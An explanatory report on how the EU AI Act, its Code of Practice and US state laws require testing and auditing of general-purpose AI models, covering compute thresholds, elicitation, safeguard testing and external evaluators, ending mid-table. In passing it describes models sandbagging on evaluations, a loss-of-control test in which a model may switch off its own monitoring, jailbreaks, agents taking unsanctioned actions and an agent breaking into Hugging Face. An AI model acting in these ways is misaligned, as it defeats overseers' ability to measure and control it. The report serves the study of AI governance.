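# Evaluation and verification of general-purpose AI models in law and codes of practice

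## Evaluations, audits and the models the laws cover

Evaluating and verifying general-purpose AI models involves testing what the most capable models can do and checking whether their developers follow the law and their own published policies. For years, developers decided for themselves how much of either to do. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to test them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026. California and New York have also passed laws, followed by Illinois in July 2026. China requires a security assessment before a public launch. In the United Kingdom, and at the federal level in the United States, government testers examine models when developers agree.

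The Act's official definitions, published by the European Commission as *Article 3*, describe a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many downstream products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The strictest EU duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

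### Tests of a model and checks on a claim

A model evaluation produces evidence about the model itself. In a capability test, testers might give the model a program with a known security hole and record whether it breaks in. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and improvise. They might wrap a request for nerve-agent instructions in a short story and see whether the model complies. A test of safeguards measures how well a particular defence holds, for example by sending several hundred disguised requests through a misuse filter and counting how many get past. A human uplift study measures how much the model improves people's performance. Researchers ask two groups of novices to plan the same laboratory procedure, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and the uplift is the difference between their results.

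Evaluations can also reveal behaviour that testers did not set out to measure. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in July 2026 nineteen cases across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A low score is weak evidence of a model's limits unless the testers worked hard to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The EU's Code of Practice has rules on elicitation.

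Other mechanisms check a claim or an organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is broader, with a qualified party examining an organisation's records, technology and statements to establish whether they are accurate or meet a standard. The clearest example is in Illinois, where from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to examine whether it has complied with the state's AI safety law and whether its internal controls work, according to the law-firm summary *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

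Conformity assessment is a term from EU product law. Under the AI Act, it means demonstrating that a "high-risk" system, such as software for screening job applicants, meets the Act's requirements for such systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) sets out two routes. Sometimes the provider may do the assessment itself, and sometimes an outside body must do it. Certification is the formal attestation at the end of an outside assessment. For example, an approved body examines a biometric identification system and issues a certificate. Accreditation tests the competence of the bodies that carry out assessments. A body that wants to assess high-risk systems applies to a national authority under Article 29 of the Act, and usually proves its competence with an accreditation certificate.

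A general-purpose model does not need a conformity assessment or a certificate to enter the EU market, because the Act's definition of conformity assessment refers only to high-risk systems. There is also no established accreditation scheme for auditors of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues propose one, along with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants.

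Tests of a model and an audit of its developer can have opposite results. An auditor may find that a developer ran every test its policy promised, even though those tests show that the model gives real help with a biological weapon. A developer that broke every rule on paperwork may still have a harmless model. An audit also needs a standard to check against, but *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI system audits, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. It also found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The meaning of "audit" varies too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the word only for examining the technology, whereas the Illinois audit is mostly about the company's conduct.

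### Who checks, and when

The developer knows the model best and can test it earliest. It also wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. An outsider brings some distance, but usually works under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the outsider publishes. The Illinois auditor, too, is someone the developer retains. (Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, audit or insure AI, so they have a stake in more outside scrutiny. The conflict of interest they describe is real all the same.)

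State bodies that test models have no product of their own to launch. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Those tests depend on the developers' cooperation, whereas the European Commission has a legal power to evaluate models itself.

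The use of a check depends on when it happens. A test before release can still affect whether the model is released. A report at release, which Illinois will require for each new or substantially modified frontier model, gives the public the developer's conclusions. A yearly audit can catch habits that no single launch reveals, though Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about a fast-changing system may mislead within days or weeks. After a critical safety incident, Illinois allows 72 hours to report it, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

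### Statutes, codes, standards and agreements

The AI Act is a statute, so it binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree to it. A developer that breaks its rules on general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to read them closely.

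A code of practice binds only those who sign it. The EU's Code dates from July 2025, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's line by line. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

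A technical standard is a specification that a standards body writes, and companies are normally free to ignore it. European standards bodies draw up "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity under EU law, which means the authorities assume that it meets the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the Code brings no such presumption. The Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards arrive.

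The voluntary agreement, under which a developer gives a tester access on negotiated terms, is the weakest instrument. No regulator can punish a company for declining to sign one. Much of the world relies on non-binding instruments. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law.

### Training compute as the trigger

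A law has to set out whom it covers before any models are tested. The EU and the US states both do this with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is practical because developers can tell early on whether they will cross a compute threshold. They reserve chips well before training starts, according to Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A developer in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

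According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the Commission treats a model trained with more than 10^23 operations as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video, with some exceptions. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois class a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier model", and the heaviest state duties apply to developers of these models that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

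For a typical language model, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the model spends about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) on making a prediction, and about four more on working out how to adjust itself. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

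6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the states' threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. That gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, which is still between the two thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) collects figures showing that real models also fall between them. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and the others come from the developers.

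| Model | Training compute | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Worked example | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, then, even OpenAI's flagship of 2025 would fall short of the state definition.

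Developers may instead count operations from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In *Thomson* (2026), the developers of a family of language models did this stage by stage. One small stage used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds at 30% of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 operations. The total for all stages of the largest model was about 4.6 × 10^23. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23, far below the EU threshold.

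The Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A distilled model can therefore get much of its ability from a parent above the threshold while its own count stays below it.

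### What a threshold can tell about danger

Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and compute is easier to measure than danger. But training compute indicates little else about a model. Two models trained with the same amount can differ in whether they refuse to help with a weapon, and the figure excludes compute used after training, when a model may "think" at length before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the existing thresholds includes this later compute, but concludes that they remain useful as a first screen.

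Specialised models are harder to classify. ESM3, a model of proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could still help with some of the steps towards a biological weapon, and that the Commission should be able to designate it. The Act allows designation below the threshold, but a protein model may not count as "general-purpose" at all, since it produces none of the language, images or video that the Commission looks for.

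A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compute for frontier training runs has doubled roughly every six months. The Act obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and the Commission has been reviewing it. As of 27 July 2026, the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets it at 10^25. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

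The thresholds rely on figures that developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of checking these figures in any of the three jurisdictions it compared. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) documents disagreement among researchers over whether thresholds are worth having at all. Some defend them if regulators execute them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside measures that track risk more closely. Thresholds are defensible as a way to decide which developers' models to examine more closely, but they become less so the more a law relies on them as a substitute for that examination.

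### Four questions for every regime

The laws and agreements differ in so many details that it helps to put the same four questions to each.

1. Who is covered? The answer may depend on compute, on revenue, on a regulator's decision, or on whether a company has agreed to take part.
2. What must be shown? A developer may have to produce test results, publish a policy, or prove that it followed the policy. No major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), so few of these duties come with a pass mark.
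3. Who checks? It may be the developer, an outsider the developer pays, or the state, and what each of them gets to see matters as much as who they are.
4. What follows from a bad result? The Commission can ask for a model to be fixed or recalled from the market. An Illinois auditor who finds a violation must explain it and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

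## The EU Code of Practice: how a model must be evaluated

A few lines in Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the wording. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and developers must document those tests. Article 55(1) also requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

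Article 55 gives no further detail on how to test. It does not specify a protocol, a minimum number of trials, how hard the testers must try, or what result would make a model too dangerous to release. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* adds only that developers must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Code of Practice supplies most of the missing detail.

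### What signing the Code proves

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and more than 1,400 people and organisations took part, according to the European Commission. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as the digital-policy project CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. A signatory may therefore rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

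Under Article 55(2), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, developers "may rely on codes of practice" until a harmonised standard is available, but only compliance with the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. Article 53(4) sets the same rule for general-purpose models at large. Some summaries credit the Code itself with this presumption, which Article 55(2) does not support. When the Code came out, for example, the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) wrote that signatories would enjoy a "presumption of conformity".

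Article 56 used to offer the Code a route to a stronger status. The Commission could approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, as Recital 117 explains in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya. CSET expected the Commission to take that step. In July 2026 the EU removed the option. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, replaced the relevant paragraph of Article 56, and under the new version the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. (The phrase "approved code of practice" survives in Articles 53 and 55, although Article 56 no longer provides for approval.)

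The distinction would matter in a dispute, because without a presumption of conformity the European Commission can find that a signatory's testing did not satisfy Article 55 even if the signatory cites the Code in its defence. It matters less day to day, because the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies that build models with systemic risk. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta had still not signed at the end of July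 2026.

A company in Meta's position must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and argue that they are adequate. The Commission then judges the argument.

For a year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that did not fully adhere to the code as acting in good faith. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was released in 2024 and exceeds the EU compute threshold, does not have to comply yet.

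### Light tests during development, a full assessment before release

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess severe risks and what it will do about them. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

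The framework must set out and justify the "trigger points" at which the developer will run lighter tests. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it can use. For example, a developer might rerun automated hacking exercises each time training compute doubles, and again before letting the model browse the web. These tests are meant to give early warning and do not have to meet the Code's full quality standards. A worrying score should lead the developer to test more broadly or start a full assessment.

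The developer must carry out the full assessment before placing the model on the EU market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse earlier work that still applies to the model.

The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include a public launch and also a company's internal use of a model, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that staff use purely for research may fall outside that definition. The lighter tests would then apply to it, but the full assessment would not yet be due.

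### Which risks the developer must look for

The developer must compile its own list of risks from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also always assess four specified risks. The Code prescribes no particular test for any of them, so the tests in the right-hand column below are only examples.

| Specified risk | What it covers | A test that would bear on it |
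|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making such attacks or accidents easier, or their effects worse | Novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model gets a chance to switch off its own monitoring |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | The model attacks a simulated company network |
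| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful people | Volunteers hold long conversations with a model that has a hidden aim |

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios describing how the harm could come about. For example, a criminal gang with a few skilled programmers might use the model to break into hospital computer systems. The attackers in the scenario later determine how hard the testers must try to get harmful help from the model.

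The developer then gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as research literature, records of past incidents and interviews with experts. It combines this with its test results to trace how the model could cause harm, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The Code allows estimates in different forms, from ranges of probability and of damage in euros to a single word such as "moderate". The AI Office will find single-word estimates much harder to compare across companies.

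### What makes an evaluation rigorous

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art" and suited to both the model and the risk. The developer can choose from a long list of methods, including question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. Where the subject matter is classified, testers can use a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions seldom reveals unexpected behaviour.

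Appendix 3.1 sets three standards for the evaluations in the full assessment. The test in the table, in which the model attacks a simulated company network, is an example of such an evaluation.

*Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the test itself. A model may pass only because it memorized the solution from its training data, or it may fail because a software bug cut its connection after ten minutes, whatever its ability. Samwald and colleagues suggest using large enough samples, repeating runs with different prompts, and closely reading the records of what the model did. They also mention canary strings, unique markers that test authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files from training data.

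*External validity* means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one because it has no security staff, or harder because it lacks the forgotten, unpatched machines that real companies tend to have. The developer can support its claim of external validity by recording such differences and testing in varied settings.

An AI system's performance can depend heavily on where it is used. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine shop in an office. A second version, with better models and tools, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The trial in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide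 to how the system performed at the newspaper.

*Reproducibility* means that someone else can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A developer might have an independent group repeat the network test, or securely give the AI Office its code, its test environment and the techniques it used to bring out the model's abilities.

### Getting the model to show what it can do

Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, because a poor prompt or too little time can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers may let the model reason for longer, give it tools, write better prompts or train it further on similar tasks. They may also improve its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and try again.

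The Code sets two minimum levels of effort. Testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the attackers in the risk scenario. If those attackers can afford a month of computing and know how to retrain a model, typing questions into it for an afternoon is not enough. Testers must also match the way people are likely to use the model. A developer that plans to sell the model as a coding agent with access to a command line has to test it with that access.

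A model may also score too low because it deliberately underperforms in a test, which is known as "sandbagging". The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and performing worse because of it. Developers must use techniques that minimise this risk. One technique is to train the model further on solved exercises. If its score then rises sharply, the first score may well have been too low. An unchanged score is less informative, because the training may have failed to bring out an ability that the model still has.

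### Testing the safeguards

A developer can argue that a capable model is safe to release because filters and refusals prevent misuse. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. Testing must include attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and retraining meant to remove the refusals. The developer must also consider how likely the safeguard is to weaken later, for example because someone invents a jailbreak that it doesn't block.

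### Staff, access and time

Appendix 3.4 covers the people doing the tests and what they need. Each team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk it is testing. A relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having developed a widely used evaluation method would each indicate suitable expertise.

Evaluators need adequate access to the model, which for some tests means more than a chat window. Where appropriate, they should see the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its activations (the internal numbers it computes along the way). They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse requests, because otherwise they could mistake a refusal for an inability. The developer must provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find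 bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a safety team can cite it when managers want to launch sooner.

### What sixty failed attempts can show

If the model attacks the simulated network 60 times and fails every time, that is evidence that its success rate is low, but it doesn't prove that the model cannot do the task.

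Let *p* be the true chance of success on each attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well unless the number of trials is small.

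| Trials without a success | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Sixty failures therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 5%. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all 60 trials about 94% of the time. If attackers ran it 10,000 times against similar targets, they could expect around ten successes. For the most serious harms, a rate of one in a thousand may be far too high, and ruling it out takes about 3,000 trials without a success, each of which may be long and expensive. The Code mentions sample size and statistical power (a test's chance of detecting a real effect) as ways to show internal validity, but it sets no numbers for either.

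The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. If the testers ran six different exercises ten times each, and the model's success depended mainly on the exercise, they would have something closer to six trials than sixty. With six trials, the exact upper bound is 39%.

Even a perfect sample only bounds the success rate under the conditions of the test. If elicitation is weak, the measured rate can be statistically sound but too low to show what a determined attacker could do. Suppose the true rate is 4% per attempt and the testers allowed one attempt per target. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts on the same target has about a 34% chance of getting in, and better tools could raise the 4% itself. If the test setting is unlike real use, nobody can work out from the 60 trials how often the model would succeed against a real network with different weaknesses. If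 the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), more trials would only give a more precise estimate of its artificially low success rate.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Commitment 4 requires the developer to make a decision based on its evidence. For each of the four specified risks, the developer must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one above the model's current level. The framework must also state which safeguards each tier requires and when the developer expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier the developer has already reached.

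The developer then applies a safety margin. The Code does not fix the margin's size, but requires it to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers get round. Suppose a framework puts the next tier at a 10% success rate in the network test, and the model succeeds in 3 of 60 attempts. The observed rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 12%, so the model may already have reached the tier, even without better tools or a more patient attacker. The margin is meant to cover this uncertainty, which a comparison of 5% with 10% ignores.

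The developer may go ahead if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The developer makes this decision itself, and the Code does not require approval from the AI Office before release.

### The Model Report

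The AI Office learns of the decision through the Model Report, which it must receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model and how the developer built it and intends it to behave, including the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In the report, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used and who influenced the decision. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. This list is useful to a regulator because the developer commits in advance to what would invalidate its explanation.

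The developer must include all evaluation results that help in understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with the risks of the fully elicited model. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer also attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which let the AI Office see for itself what the model did. If a bug or a refusal had spoiled 20% of the runs, five random samples would include at least one spoiled run about 67% of the time. If it had spoiled 5%, the chance would fall to about 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need them to find less common faults.

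A developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must then hand over an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any information about major changes in the risk landscape. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete test results.

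The developer must keep the report current. A serious incident, a new tool or a better evaluation method can undermine the original justification and so require an update. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete a new full assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed or a more capable model will follow within a month. A further exemption covers models that are "similarly safe" to one already assessed.

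The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny, and fairly, since academics and journalists cannot check an evaluation from a high-level description of its results.

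### Can developers set their own limits?

Developers write the tiers that decide whether they may release their own products. CSET accepts that developers choose how much risk to tolerate, but argues that they must define their tiers beforehand and so cannot adjust them to suit a particular launch. This is only partly convincing, because "beforehand" may mean two weeks before release, when a developer will already have seen plenty of test results. A developer can also update its framework later, although it must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office. These rules make it hard to change a limit quietly, but they do much less about a limit that was too generous from the start. To correct that, the AI Office would have to challenge the developer's justification.

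### The meaning of "state of the art"

The Code relies on the phrase "state of the art", which its glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. The definition doesn't specify a test or a score, and it depends partly on the views of the companies it applies to.

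There is still a good argument for leaving the choice of method open. Models improve quickly, and a list of approved tests from July 2025 would by now include many that every leading model passes. A signatory must also record why it chose a method, so that it can justify the choice if the AI Office asks. The drawback is uncertainty, because for now two developers can run quite different tests for the same risk and both believe that they comply.

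### How far anyone can trust the tests

More fundamentally, nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well. Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols", but the Code substitutes for harmonised standards that do not yet exist. Before the Code took effect, CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the AI companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The tests they did report seemed to lack validity. Samwald and colleagues themselves describe finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge".

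The Code uses immature tests cautiously, with safety margins, open-ended testing and monitoring after release. This is reasonable, and better than waiting for the science to mature while companies release models anyway. It works best where tests are imprecise but point in the right direction. It works less well for loss of control, because a model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and a safety margin does not correct a misleading score.

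### Models that act on their own

Rules about models may not suit AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system with clear boundaries at release, a fairly stable level of risk, and a clear division of responsibility among the people involved. These assumptions are less reliable for agents. They also warn that the discretion the Act gives developers could weaken its limits on agents, although they credit the Code with requiring extensive measures against misuse.

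The Code does cover much of what agents do. Its list of risk sources includes autonomous operation, long-term planning, tool use and collusion with other AI systems. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soares reports that experts saw the incident as both a loss of control and a cyberattack, which are among the Code's four specified risks. The duties to test a model with the tools it is likely to have, and to update the report when those tools change, also suit agents well.

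The developer must match its evaluations to the uses it plans or considers for its own model and to the known uses of similar models. The weakness is that the developer may not know about every use. A company that buys access and connects the model to its payment system may never tell the developer, and the safety chapter does not require that company to test the model.

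## The EU Code of Practice: independent external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires a developer that has signed the Code to have qualified external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own testing, as part of the full assessment before release. The external tests must meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the developer's own. The developer may skip external testing for a particular risk only if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

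Companies that have not signed the Code have no explicit duty to use independent external evaluators. Recital 114 of the AI Act mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder in *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. A non-signatory such as Meta can therefore argue that its own testers are enough.

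### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

The developer first needs a "safe reference model" for the risk. This can be a model that has passed the Code's full assessment, provided the AI Office has received its Model Report. It can also be any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even if nobody tested it to the Code's standards. Either way, the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A competitor's model will rarely qualify, because the developer would normally need its parameters and everything else a full assessment requires.

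Samwald and colleagues then set three tests for the new model:

1. The developer foresees no materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk.
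3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk in a material way, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

Suppose a developer's reference model solves 205 of 500 hacking exercises, and a new version is cheaper to run but has the same tools and filters. If the new version also solves 205, and the developer foresees no new kind of attack, the developer can skip outside testing for cyber offence. It would still need to make the comparison separately for biological weapons and every other risk.

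Now suppose the new version solves 220 exercises, or 44%. If the two models were equally able, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from roughly −3 to +9 percentage points, so the new version could be no better at hacking or a good deal better, though the developer might call the increase minor. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, so a careful developer would run more exercises or explain why a nine-point gain would not matter. If the new version could also use a command line that the reference model lacked, it might not qualify for the exemption even with identical scores, because the third test covers tools.

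A model that passes can later serve as a reference model, once the developer has completed its assessment and sent in the report. Appendix 2 does not expressly stop small gains from adding up this way. Ten releases, each one point better than the last, would end ten points above the original, possibly without an outsider testing any of them. The developer has to justify each comparison in the Model Report, so the AI Office could spot the pattern, but only by comparing several reports.

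If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows it is more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference model or carry out whatever it skipped. The exemption also removes the duty to give outsiders special access after release for the risk concerned, and a developer whose model qualifies does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

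### When the search fails

The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search. The developer must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint an evaluator, it may proceed on its internal tests, but when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must allow for extra uncertainty from the missing outside evaluation, though the Code doesn't specify how much.

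This exemption is easy to defend while there are few good evaluators. It is also open to abuse, because a search can fail when the developer offers too little money or insists on confidentiality terms that no serious evaluator would sign. The Code requires developers to search early but does not specify that their offer must be reasonable. Developers must justify the exemption in the Model Report, which at least gives the AI Office a chance to ask what they offered.

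### Who counts as independent and qualified

An independent external evaluator is a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The definition does not specify when a fee from the developer would make an evaluator financially dependent.

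Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are evaluating, as well as skill and experience in testing models. For biological risk, virologists who had never evaluated a model would not qualify, nor would a machine-learning team with no biologist. Evaluators must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

For now, the developer decides who meets these conditions and explains its choice in the Model Report. The AI Office has begun work on firmer requirements. In June 2026 it invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Applicants needed experience with high-quality evaluations or a strong record of writing on AI governance. The workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint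 for its own evaluations.

### What the developer owes them

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of support as the internal team. This support includes information suited to the risk and the method, such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier evaluation results. People who could access the unreleased model's parameters may first have to pass a background check.

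The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission, because it could otherwise train its next model on the test questions.

In the Model Report, the developer describes the access and resources it gave the external evaluator. It may instead arrange for the evaluator to send this information directly to the AI Office. This is the better option, because a developer has little reason to emphasize that it gave the evaluator little time. The developer must also report whether and how the external results influenced its decision to release the model, though it does not have to follow the evaluator's advice.

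### Eight weeks before a release

A 20-business-day call followed by the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations takes eight weeks if there are no public holidays. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027 and notifies the Commission on the day it opens the call.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer notifies the Commission and opens the call |
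| 1 February | The call closes, outside testing starts, and the safety framework is due |
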